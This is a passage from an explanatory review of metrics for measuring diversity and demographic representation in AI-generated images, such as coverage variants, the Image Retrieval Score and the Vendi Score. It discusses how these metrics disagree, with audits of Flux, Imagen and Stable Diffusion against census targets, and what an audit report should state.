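The other remedy is to split the real images by group and calculate coverage for each group, as in the third column of the table above. Hall, Ross and colleagues (2023) did this for regions of the world in *DIG In*, using pictures of objects instead of people. Their main reference set, GeoDE, consists of photographs that residents of six regions took of everyday objects such as cars, stoves and bags. They selected 27 kinds of object, with 180 photographs of each from every region, and generated matching numbers of images with five text-to-image models.

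When prompts named only the object, the same set of generated images covered each region's photographs about equally well. With a region added to the prompt, as in "car in Africa", coverage tended to be lower for Africa, West Asia and East Asia than for Europe and the Americas. The generated African cars were almost all boxy SUVs in rural or desert settings, which are rare in the real photographs. Naming a country instead of a region usually raised coverage.

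Coverage was also lower for two newer versions of a latent diffusion model than for an older one. Hall and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that extra training on attractive images made the newer versions' output less like ordinary photographs. That would be similar to the effect of selecting good-looking faces.

An advantage of this approach is that the labels describe real photographs, not generated ones. GeoDE's labels record where each photograph was taken, so they don't depend on a program's guess. Hall and colleagues suggest extending their method to demographic groups by using a reference collection in which participants reported their own ethnicity and gender.

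The result depends on the reference collection, just as Δ depends on the target. Hall and colleagues repeated the comparison with DollarStreet, which concentrates on poor and remote households. Adding the region to the prompt had lowered coverage for Africa when GeoDE was the reference, but it raised coverage with DollarStreet, probably because the stereotyped settings in the generated images resemble that collection more closely.

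A group's separate score also depends on the prompt. If the auditor names each group in the prompt and generates equally many images for each, coverage measures how much of the group's variety the generator can produce on request. To measure how often the group appears when the prompt doesn't name it, the auditor has to compare images from a neutral prompt with each group's photographs. The 2% class in the table could have a coverage of 0 with the prompt "a person" and 0.97 with a prompt that names it.

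### Counting more than one generated image

Because coverage requires only one generated image in each neighbourhood, a few well-placed images can cover a crowded region of the embedding space. Salvy and colleagues propose Clipped Coverage, which counts how many generated images each neighbourhood contains, up to a maximum of k. A neighbourhood with k or more contributes 1, and one with fewer contributes its number divided by k:

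raw score = average over real images of min(generated images in the neighbourhood / k, 1)

The maximum prevents a surplus in one place from making up for a shortage in another. With k = 5, it also lowers a perfect generator's raw score to about 0.75, because many neighbourhoods contain fewer than five generated images by chance. Salvy and colleagues therefore calculated the raw score expected when a given share of the generated images is noise, and used it to convert the raw score. A Clipped Coverage of 0.8 means the set covers the real images as well as a set of 80% real images and 20% noise would.

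Clipped Coverage responds more strongly than ordinary coverage when a class becomes rarer. In a region where a generator produces half as many images as it should, ordinary coverage falls from 0.97 to 0.87, but the raw clipped score falls from 0.75 to 0.47. Salvy and colleagues tested the loss of a rare class by adding pictures of trucks to the real set only, and Clipped Coverage fell as the trucks became more common. But if a class with 2% of the real images vanished and the other classes took its place, the score would fall by only about 0.02, as ordinary coverage would.

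On the face dataset FFHQ, the best generator tested scored about 0.4, which means its coverage was as poor as if 60% of the images had been noise. It doesn't mean that 60% of the generated faces were bad or that 60% of the people in the photographs had no counterpart.

An overall score can mislead an auditor concerned about rare groups. Salvy and colleagues tested truncation, which moves a GAN's images towards the average, on StyleGAN pictures of bedrooms. When they lowered the truncation parameter from 1 to 0.7, Clipped Coverage rose because more generated images landed in the crowded regions of the real data. The score fell only at 0.5, when many real images no longer had any generated neighbours. Maluleke and colleagues found that truncation makes minority faces rarer. If Clipped Coverage responds to truncation the same way for faces, a developer who adjusted truncation to get the highest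 score could reduce a minority's share of the generated images.

### Telling scarce images from missing ones

*CADMA* (2026) separates several kinds of failure that coverage combines. It starts with a neighbourhood around each real image, as before, but then pairs real images with generated ones. A pair is allowed only if the generated image lies in the real image's neighbourhood, and each image can belong to only one pair. An algorithm finds the largest possible number of pairs. With equally many real and generated images, N of each, the scores are

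capacity-aware coverage = pairs / N

mode dropping = (covered real images − pairs) / N

mode collapse = (generated images in any neighbourhood − pairs) / N

In the earlier example, class C should have 10 of the 100 portraits. Suppose the ten real portraits of class C are so similar that one generated portrait can lie in the neighbourhoods of all ten, and that the generator covers the other classes perfectly.

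| Generated portraits of class C | Coverage | Capacity-aware coverage | Mode dropping | Mode collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

When a generator produces only one of the ten expected portraits of class C, ordinary coverage is still perfect. Capacity-aware coverage falls to 0.91 because the one generated portrait can be paired with only one real portrait. The nine unpaired real portraits count as mode dropping, and the nine surplus portraits of classes A and B count as mode collapse.

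The names are easy to misread. In this scheme, mode dropping means that a kind of image is present but too scarce, so the score returns to 0 when class C vanishes. Only the coverage scores show that loss. An auditor who looked only at mode dropping would conclude that the generator with no portraits of class C was better than the one with a single portrait.

The researchers tested the scores on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, in a setup where the correct coverage was known. They took two equal sets of real pictures, treated one as generated, and gradually replaced its images from nine classes with images from the tenth, which lowered the correct coverage from 1 towards 0.1. On average, capacity-aware coverage was off by 0.04, Clipped Coverage by 0.05, ordinary coverage by 0.24 and recall by 0.25. Ordinary coverage and recall, the two older scores, are therefore much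 too high when a generator's output is badly concentrated.

The researchers also compared nine face generators with FFHQ. A latent diffusion model had the highest capacity-aware coverage, at 0.61, while StyleGAN2-ADA reached only 0.28. Maluleke and colleagues found that a GAN trained on FFHQ kept roughly the right racial proportions. The two results are compatible because a generator can show each group at the right frequency and still miss much of the variety within every group.

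Stronger prompt guidance improved two scores and worsened a third. For a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it raised capacity-aware coverage from 0.79 to 0.83 and cut mode dropping from 0.09 to 0.04, but it also raised mode collapse from 0.04 to 0.15. More of the generated images were realistic enough to match a real one, but many of them crowded into the same regions.

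An auditor can use these methods more directly by looking at the real images that remain uncovered. For StyleGAN-XL trained on CIFAR-10, these included old-fashioned aircraft and roosters, and the surplus generated images included many red cars. An auditor looking through uncovered face images might find that many show people in wheelchairs. This could suggest a class nobody had thought to list, and the auditor could then count labelled images to measure how far its frequency has fallen.

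### The Image Retrieval Score

In *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*, Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure diversity without choosing a neighbourhood size. For each generated image, their program marks the most similar real image as "learned". If many generated images are most similar to the same few real ones, the generator lacks variety. They compare this to rolling a die that supposedly has 1,000 sides and getting only 10 different results in 1,000 rolls, which would mean something is wrong with the die.

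The number of different real images a generator reaches depends on how many images it has produced, so the researchers estimate how many it could eventually reach. Suppose there are 10,000 real images and 1,000 generated ones. A generator equally likely to reach any of the 10,000 would reach about 952 different ones. A generator limited to 2,000 of them, each equally likely, would reach about 787. If an auditor counts 787, the estimate is 2,000 out of 10,000, or 0.20.

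Real photographs also fail to reach every image in such a test, because some images in an embedding space are rarely the nearest neighbour of anything. The Image Retrieval Score corrects for this by dividing the generator's estimate by the same estimate for a separate set of real photographs. If the estimate for those photographs were 0.80, the generator in the example would score 0.25.

They checked the Image Retrieval Score by removing classes from a set of real ImageNet pictures. The score was almost proportional to the number of classes that remained, and it was close to 1 when all 1,000 were present. Recall levelled off at about 0.8 even with every class present. Coverage levelled off at 0.97, as the formula above predicts, and was much too high when only a few classes remained. The Image Retrieval Score is therefore easy to interpret, but it gives a small group little weight. Removing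 20 of 1,000 equally common classes would lower it by about 0.02.

The most diverse model that Dombrowski and colleagues tested had 77% of the diversity of its training data. This was EDM-2-XL, a large diffusion model, generating the same number of images for each ImageNet class. The smallest model in the same family scored 46%. No model scored above 38% when run without a specified class, though most of these models weren't designed for that. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current generators.

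Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the best model would never exceed 77%, however many images it produced. The method doesn't fully support this, because it assumes that a generator reaches all the images it has learned equally often. A generator that reached some real images often and others very rarely would look much like one that could never reach the rare ones. The correction with real photographs removes some of this error, but only if the photographs' frequencies are similarly uneven. The 77% is better understood as a measure of how concentrated the output is than as a firm limit.

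Dombrowski and colleagues also applied the score to gender. As a reference set, they used generated pictures instead of real photographs, prompting the text-to-image model DeepFloyd IF for equal numbers of men and women in various jobs. They then generated more pictures without naming a gender. For every job, and for the word "human", the score was about 0.5, the value expected if one gender is perfectly represented and the other is missing. The loss is clear because the reference set is half men and half women. But they had to name both genders to build that set, and counting the women and men in the new pictures would have revealed the same imbalance.

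### Do generated images vary less than real ones?

Farnia and colleagues compared the Vendi Scores of real and generated sets of the same size. Real ImageNet photographs scored 2,534, while six generators trained on them scored between 1,655 and 2,280. On FFHQ, real faces scored 513 and the best of eight generators scored 344. The researchers repeated the comparison with four embedding networks, and the real images always scored at least as high as the generated ones.

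The sets have to be the same size because the Vendi Score rises with the number of images, since a larger set has room to show more variety. Farnia and colleagues prove that the expected value of the score's logarithm never falls as a set grows. If one image is left out at random, the similarity structure of the remaining images is, on average, that of the full set. The logarithm of the score is the entropy of this structure, and the entropy of an average is at least as large as the average entropy.

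A Vendi Score calculated from too few images is too low. For n images of r equally common kinds that have nothing in common, the entropy behind the score is too low by about (r − 1)/2n. A set of 10,000 images of 1,024 such kinds would therefore score about 970 instead of 1,024. Photographs vary much more than this. For real images from ImageNet, FFHQ and other collections, the score was still rising at 20,000 images, about the largest set for which it could be calculated exactly. A Vendi Score from 500 portraits is therefore not comparable with one from 5,000, even if both sets come from the same generator.

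Farnia and colleagues suggest that this effect could also explain part of the gap between real and generated images. A training set is finite, so it contains less variety than the world it comes from, and a generator that imitates it will have less variety too. This can't explain the whole gap, so generators must lose further variety during training or sampling. A program that returned 20,000 random photographs from a training set of a million would repeat very few of them, and its Vendi Score would be almost the same as that of real images.

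Smaller training sets make diversity loss much worse. The researchers trained StyleGAN-XL on all of ImageNet, half of it, and a tenth of it.

| Training images | Vendi Score | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,203 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Half | 1,432 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| A tenth | 255 | 0.42 | 0.93 |

A tenth of ImageNet is still about 100,000 photographs, and copies of randomly chosen ones would have scored far higher than 255, so the generator failed to reproduce most of the variety even in its training data. Farnia and colleagues did not examine groups of people separately. If the same loss occurs within groups, a minority with few training images would lose more of its variety than the majority, as Yu and colleagues found for some rare attributes.

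They also tested a way to restore variety. As a diffusion model removes noise, the program adjusts the image at regular intervals to make it less similar to those generated earlier. On a model trained on ImageNet, this raised the Vendi Score from 604 to 672, or to 751 with a related measure that is faster to compute. Real images scored 1,748 in the same test. Coverage also rose, from 0.64 to 0.73 and 0.74 respectively. This is better evidence that the added variety resembled that of real photographs, because the method is designed to raise the Vendi Score.

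### What each score needs

All these scores need a neural network to compare images, and the table shows what else an auditor has to supply.

| Score | Real images | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Mean LPIPS distance | No | None |
| Mean cosine similarity | No | None |
| Vendi Score | No | A similarity formula and sets of equal size |
| Recall | Yes | A neighbourhood size (k) |
| Reference coverage | Yes | A neighbourhood size, often 5 |
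| Clipped Coverage | Yes | A neighbourhood size, 5 in the tests by Salvy and colleagues |
| Capacity-aware coverage | Yes | A neighbourhood size, 20 or 70 in the researchers' tests, and equally many real and generated images |
| Image Retrieval Score | Yes | A second set of real images for the correction |

Coverage depends on the neighbourhood size k and the number of generated images. When the real and generated sets are the same size, a perfect generator has an expected coverage of 0.50 with k = 1, 0.97 with k = 5 and 0.999 with k = 10. With k = 5, its expected coverage falls to 0.87 if there are half as many generated images as real ones, and to about 0.08 for 16 portraits from one prompt and 1,000 real photographs. Scores that compare generated images with real ones are therefore suitable for large pools of images, while LPIPS, cosine similarity and the Vendi Score also work for the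 few pictures that a user receives from one request.

The choice of embedding is harder to correct for. Dombrowski and colleagues used nine networks, one of them untrained, to find the most similar real image for each face in a set of FFHQ photographs. At least five of the nine chose the same match for only about 3% of the faces. Hall and colleagues used an older network, Inception v3, and warn that it was trained on a collection with few pictures from outside Western countries. It may therefore be better at recognising differences among Western scenes than among others.

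If a network gives two ethnic groups nearly the same embeddings, none of these scores can detect that one group has replaced the other. An auditor can check for this before testing a generator, with the kind of experiment Dombrowski and colleagues ran on ImageNet classes. The auditor takes a varied set of real portraits, replaces everyone from one group with people from another, and recalculates the score. If the score doesn't change, it can't detect that loss in generated portraits either.

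## Why do diversity scores disagree, and how can they be compared?

Suppose we describe each image with two numbers, one for the class of the person shown (0 or 1) and one for the background (from 0 to 10). Here are two sets of four images.

| | Images (class, background) | Mean distance between pairs | Classes present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 10), (0, 10) | 6.67 | 1 |
| Set B | (0, 5), (0, 5), (1, 5), (1, 5) | 0.67 | 2 |

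Each set has six pairs. Two pairs consist of identical images, and the images in the other four are 10 apart in A and 1 apart in B. The mean distances are therefore 40/6 for A and 4/6 for B, so A is ten times as diverse as B by this score. But everyone in A belongs to the same class. Against a target of equal class shares, A has a diversity loss (Δ) of 1 and B has a Δ of 0.

Both calculations are correct. The mean distance measures all the variation in the images, and here the background varies over a wider range than the class. If the two classes were 10 apart instead of 1, the sets would score the same, and if the classes were further apart, B would score higher. In a real embedding, the network determines how much each kind of difference contributes to the distance.

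The Vendi Score, which measures the effective number of different images in a set, could produce a third result. If its similarity formula gives 1 for identical images and 0 for all others, both sets score 2.

### Three generators, several rankings

One such disagreement appears in Mucher and colleagues' audit of Flux Schnell, Imagen 4 Fast and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, which used 150 prompts that never mention race. Fifty name an occupation, 50 an American place and 50 a surname, as in "A person with the last name Kim". The US census gives the racial make-up for each occupation, place and surname, which serves as the target for that prompt. The approach comes from American discrimination law, where unfavourable treatment of certain names or neighbourhoods can be evidence of racial bias.

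The researchers generated 100 images per prompt, or 15,000 per generator, all in the style of a plain ID photo. Gemini labelled each person's race, and a program measured skin colour. They also calculated the cosine similarity between images, using CLIP embeddings of the whole picture and embeddings from a face-recognition network.

| | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
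|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance from census, all prompts | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |
| Places only | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Occupations only | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Surnames only | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| Variety of skin tones | Middle | Lowest | Highest |
| Mean similarity, CLIP (higher means more alike) | 0.500 | 0.592 | 0.614 |

Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census and had the most varied skin tones, yet its images had the most similar embeddings. These results are compatible. It generated fewer White people and more Asian people than the census target for prompts such as "a CEO", which increased its distance from the census. It also generated Black people with much darker skin than the other two generators did, which widened its range of skin tones. But its portraits could still share a composition and a type of face, which would make their embeddings similar.

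Imagen's portraits vary little in skin tone partly because few of them show Black people. Gemini labelled only 172 of the 15,000 portraits as Black, about 1%. Imagen also gave people labelled Hispanic and Asian lighter skin than the other two generators did.

The scores can also conflict on a single prompt. For the surname Kim, all three generators were within 0.1 of the census, among the best results in the audit, but Imagen's portraits for that name were unusually alike. Mucher and colleagues measure this with a homogeneity gap, the mean similarity within a group of images minus their mean similarity to images outside it. Imagen's gap was 0.237 for Kim and 0.239 for Nguyen. Matching the census partly causes these high gaps, because nearly everyone with these surnames should be Asian, and portraits of people who share an ethnicity tend to have more similar embeddings. A high gap is a reason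 to look at the images, but it doesn't prove that the generator is producing a stereotype.

By the same measure, portraits labelled Black resembled one another more than those of any other race in all three generators, a problem that the overall averages do not show. The effect was strongest in Flux, with a gap of 0.110 between faces, although Flux had the most varied faces overall. Asian portraits had larger gaps with CLIP than with the face network (0.106 against 0.083 for Imagen), which suggests that much of their similarity came from the style of the picture.

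Some of these comparisons involve very few images. Imagen's darkest-skinned portraits had an average facial similarity of 0.405, more than twice the 0.183 for the next group, but there were only 40 of them. If most came from a few prompts, the prompts could explain part of the similarity.

### A score with an unclear direction

In *Diverse Diffusion*, Zameshina and colleagues spaced out Stable Diffusion's starting noise. To test this method, they averaged LPIPS, which measures the distance between two images, over pairs of images made from the same prompt.

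| Method | Average LPIPS |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Stable Diffusion | 0.354 |
| EntiGen (adds phrases such as "irrespective of their gender") | 0.325 |
| Spaced-out starting noise | 0.294 |

The paper says that a lower score means more diversity and concludes that its method beats both alternatives. On the standard reading, a lower LPIPS means that the images are more alike, so the conclusion should be reversed. The paper doesn't say whether the score was first converted into a similarity. Its wording is also inconsistent, because elsewhere it treats a small "LPIPS distance" as a sign that a prompt's images lacked diversity.

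If they converted LPIPS, for example by subtracting it from 1, the average distance rose from 0.646 to 0.706 and the images became about 9% more varied. If they reported ordinary LPIPS, the average distance fell by 17%. Ordinary Stable Diffusion would then be the most varied of the three, and spacing out the noise, which appeared to help with every prompt in batches of 50, would have reduced variety for every prompt.

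Running the program on two copies of the same picture would show whether it measures distance (a result of 0) or similarity (a result of 1). Zameshina and colleagues released their code, so in principle anyone could run this check.

Their finding that rare combinations of ethnicity and gender appeared in more batches doesn't depend on the answer. It is also compatible with a real fall in LPIPS, since a batch can gain classes while its backgrounds and poses become more uniform, as in set B. With the same method, batches also included images dominated by different colours more often, by more than 2.5 times in some of the rarest cases. This is weak evidence that variety increased, because colour is only one of the things that affect LPIPS.

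Another limitation of the comparison is that the method spaces out the noise within a batch, but the pairs in the table didn't have to come from the same batch. The averages therefore don't directly measure the diversity a user would see in one batch.

### Do the scores agree with people?

One way to choose between conflicting scores is to ask people which set looks more diverse, but their answer depends on which attribute they are asked to judge. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, built sets of eight images that resemble A and B. One set might show roses in eight colours, another eight kinds of flower that are all red, and a third eight kinds of flower in eight colours. The roses are more diverse than the red flowers for the attribute "colour".

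When raters compared two sets without being told the attribute, they chose the intended answer 26.7% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Naming the attribute raised this to 53.3%, and asking raters to count the different colours in each set before choosing raised it to 77.9%. Without a named attribute the question is vague, and a rater could reasonably call eight kinds of red flower diverse, so the low first figure doesn't show that people are bad at seeing variety.

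Even the intended answers had flaws. One set was supposed to show chairs in many materials, but every rater counted only three or four, because materials such as iron and aluminium looked alike in the pictures.

The researchers then used the counting method to compare five generators from 2024 or earlier on 86 pairs of a concept and an attribute, such as an apple and its colour. Raters agreed closely (Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was above 0.8). The Vendi Score rated the same set as more diverse in about 65% of the comparisons where raters saw a difference, while chance would give 50%. That share rose to about 80% when the raters' counts for the two sets differed by more than four. No embedding did much better than chance at recognising sets that raters considered equally diverse.

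The choice of embedding also affected the ranking of generators. Imagen 3 scored as significantly more diverse than Flux 1.1 with embeddings from Inception, an older object-recognition network. The difference wasn't significant in the raters' judgments, or with an embedding from a vision-language model that also received a question about the attribute. Albuquerque and colleagues report that none of the embeddings reversed the raters' conclusions. Individual errors partly cancel out over 86 prompts, so a score that is unreliable for one user's eight pictures can still be useful for ranking generators.

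Giving the network a question about the attribute did little to make it ignore backgrounds. Relevant questions such as "What is the color of the apple?" gave no consistent advantage over unrelated ones such as "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", so the embeddings apparently depended almost entirely on the picture. Instructing Gemini 2.5 Flash to count the values of the named attribute worked better. On the constructed sets, it matched the intended answers more often than the human raters did.

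This study excluded prompts about people, so it doesn't show how well the Vendi Score matches judgements of ethnic variety. Albuquerque and colleagues suggest that their method could measure demographic diversity without classifying anyone. But raters who count the ethnicities in a set still sort faces into groups, even if they don't record the labels.

Human tests can also measure something other than diversity. Salvy and colleagues compared Clipped Coverage, their stricter version of reference coverage, with how often people mistook generated images for real ones. The correlation exceeded 0.8 on three image datasets but was not significant on the face dataset FFHQ. Such mistakes are a sign of realism, and a generator whose portraits all look real could still draw the same person every time.

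### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can compare diversity scores without human judgement by testing them on data whose true diversity they know. Salvy and colleagues drew two sets of 25,000 points from the same 32-dimensional bell-shaped distribution and treated one set as generated. They added one bad point to the generated set and one outlier to the real set, then gradually shifted the generated points in one direction or the other. A sound score should fall by the same amount for equal shifts in either direction. Clipped Coverage and ordinary coverage did, but recall, which is sensitive to bad generated images, did not.

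Salvy and colleagues also ran a set of checks published in 2025 by Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, who had concluded that all existing scores of this kind were flawed. Clipped Coverage passed 14 of the 30 checks for coverage, and ordinary coverage passed 13. Clipped Coverage narrowly failed two checks because it scored 0.947 and 0.941 when the real and generated data came from the same distribution, and the benchmark required at least 0.95. Salvy and colleagues consider that limit too strict and dispute some of the other criteria.

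One of the less disputable failures is more worrying for audits of people. In that check, the real and generated data do not overlap in one dimension but are identical in many others, and none of the seven coverage scores responded as it should. A generator that gets lighting, clothes and backgrounds right but always draws the wrong class of person would produce a similar pattern.

Teo and colleagues tested whether similarity between images can reveal class frequencies directly. They used a score by Keswani and colleagues, called Diversity, which compares an image set with a balanced control set using the inner features of VGG-16, an object-recognition network. For two classes, the result δ is supposed to equal the share of one class minus the share of the other, so

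implied share of the first class = (δ + 1) / 2

A set with 80% women and 20% men should have a δ of 0.6, for example.

The researchers drew real celebrity photographs in known proportions, from an even split to 90% of one class. For gender, the implied shares were close to the true ones, with an average relative error of 2.8%. For black hair, the original network made large errors, especially in the most uneven sets, but retraining it on celebrity photographs labelled for that attribute reduced them considerably. For "young" and "attractive", comparing features gave inaccurate shares even after retraining, although the retrained networks had learned enough to classify individual faces correctly about 78% and 84% of the time, respectively.

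The good result for gender also weakened on generated faces.

| StyleGAN2 faces | Human labels | Share implied by Diversity | Share counted by a VGG-16 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 64.2% | 55.0% | 53.2% |
| Black hair | 64.3% | 58.2% | 60.3% |

The Diversity method was slightly more accurate for gender, and slightly less accurate for hair, than counting with the same type of network. It avoids few of the problems of labelling because it needs a control set with known class frequencies and, for harder attributes, labelled images for retraining. The CLEAM correction described earlier was far more accurate for both attributes.

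### What makes two results comparable?

If an audit publishes its class counts, readers can calculate any score based on class frequencies, but no formula converts LPIPS into a Vendi Score or reference coverage. To compare distance-based results from two audits, someone has to run the same program on both sets of images, so the auditors need to publish the images, or at least the embeddings if both used the same network.

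Even scores with the same name may not be comparable. A cosine similarity of 0.6 has no fixed meaning, because each network spreads images differently over the scale. An auditor can make the number interpretable by also reporting the score for an equally large set of real portraits. Without that reference point, readers can't tell whether the gap between Flux's 0.500 and Stable Diffusion's 0.614 is large.

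Set size affects some scores more than others. The mean distance between pairs of images has the same expected value for 16 images as for 1,600, although the smaller set gives a less precise estimate. Total variation distance tends to be too high in small sets, which makes a generator look worse, because chance creates some gap between the measured class shares and the target shares. If four classes should have 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the images, a perfect generator has an average distance of about 0.06 with 100 images per prompt, but about 0.15 with 16.

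A small change in a prompt's wording can affect the score more than any of these factors. Teo and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the prompts "A photo with the face of one person" and "A photo with the face of a person". By human labels, women made up 22.6% of the faces for "one person" and 54.8% for "a person". Although the two prompts mean the same thing, Δ measured against an even split falls from 0.55 to 0.10.

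The uncertainty of an average also depends on which prompts are used. Mucher and colleagues give Flux's average distance from the census a 95% interval of 0.309 to 0.320. Results for individual prompts had a standard deviation of 0.174, so a different random selection of 150 prompts could easily move the average by nearly 0.03. The published interval is much narrower, presumably because it covers only the chance variation between images. With a wider interval, Stable Diffusion would still be clearly further from the census than Flux and Imagen, but the 0.002 difference between those two is too small to be meaningful. The researchers chose names, jobs and places in which each racial group was well represented instead of selecting prompts at random, so the averages don't describe typical requests.

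The choice of labeller affects some embedding scores as well as class frequencies. Mucher and colleagues grouped portraits by Gemini's race labels to calculate homogeneity within each race, so that calculation also includes the faces that Gemini wrongly labelled Hispanic.

The table shows what a comparable report should state, with an invented audit as the example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Direction | Mean LPIPS distance; higher means more varied, and two identical images score 0 |
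| Scale | 0.58, compared with 0.66 for real portraits in sets of the same size |
| Embedding | Name and version of the network, and the layer used |
| Set size | 100 images for each of 150 prompts, scored separately and then averaged |
| Prompts | Full wording, how the auditor chose them, and whether the service rewrites them |
| Generator | Version, date, guidance strength and any filtering of the results |
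| Labeller | Name, list of classes, and error rates for each class on a hand-checked sample |
| Target | Equal shares, with the reason for that choice |
| Uncertainty | One interval for chance between images and another for the choice of prompts |
| Data | Class counts for every prompt, and the images themselves |

If two published audits lack this information, readers can still compare how the audits rank the same generators, but they shouldn't compare the scores themselves.

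### One combined score or several?

A single score is useful to a school that needs to pick one product, and to a developer who needs a definite target when training a model to be more diverse. With several scores, companies can easily advertise only the favourable one. In the audit by Mucher and colleagues, Stable Diffusion ranked first for variety of skin tones, Flux for closeness to the census overall, and Imagen for closeness to the census on occupations and surnames, so each company could claim a first place.

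A combined score needs weights, and changing the weights can change which generator comes first. Suppose an auditor ranks Flux, Imagen and Stable Diffusion from 1 (best) to 3 on closeness to the census, variety of skin tones and variety of embeddings, and then averages the ranks. Flux comes first with 1.33, and Imagen and Stable Diffusion tie at 2.33. If skin tone counts for more than two-thirds of the total, Stable Diffusion comes first instead. No choice of weights puts Imagen ahead of Flux, because Flux is equal or better on all three measures. Readers can see this from the separate scores without agreeing on weights, but not from the averages.

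A combined score can also hide the loss of a class. An auditor might divide each set's mean distance by 6.67 and average the result with the share of classes present. Set A would get (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75 and set B would get (0.1 + 1) / 2 = 0.55. Set A scores higher even though it lacks a class, and this remains true unless the share of classes gets more than about 64% of the weight.

Multiplying the scores instead of averaging them can keep varied backgrounds from hiding a missing class. If one of the factors is 1 − Δ, the product is zero whenever a class is missing. But a small set of generated images often misses a rare class by chance, so many good generators would also score zero.

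Mucher and colleagues acknowledge that a combined score would make their audit easier to use, but they think it would lose necessary detail. In *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation*, Michelessa, Hurter and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that no single metric covers every definition of diversity, and that such metrics are too abstract for ordinary users. They interviewed eight people, most of them designers or artists, about choosing pictures. Six judged a set diverse if it covered a wide range of labels, such as different architectural styles. One wanted most of the images to share a composition, with a few exceptions, so a score that rewards equal shares would have rated that person's preferred set lower. Eight people are too few to represent all users, but their answers show that even people with similar tasks can want different kinds of variety.

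There is a better case for publishing several scores and stating, before any images are generated, which one takes priority. An auditor worried about missing groups could require Δ to stay below a stated limit for each sensitive attribute, with enough images to measure it, and use a distance-based score only to choose among the generators that pass. Set A would then fail the Δ requirement regardless of its varied backgrounds.
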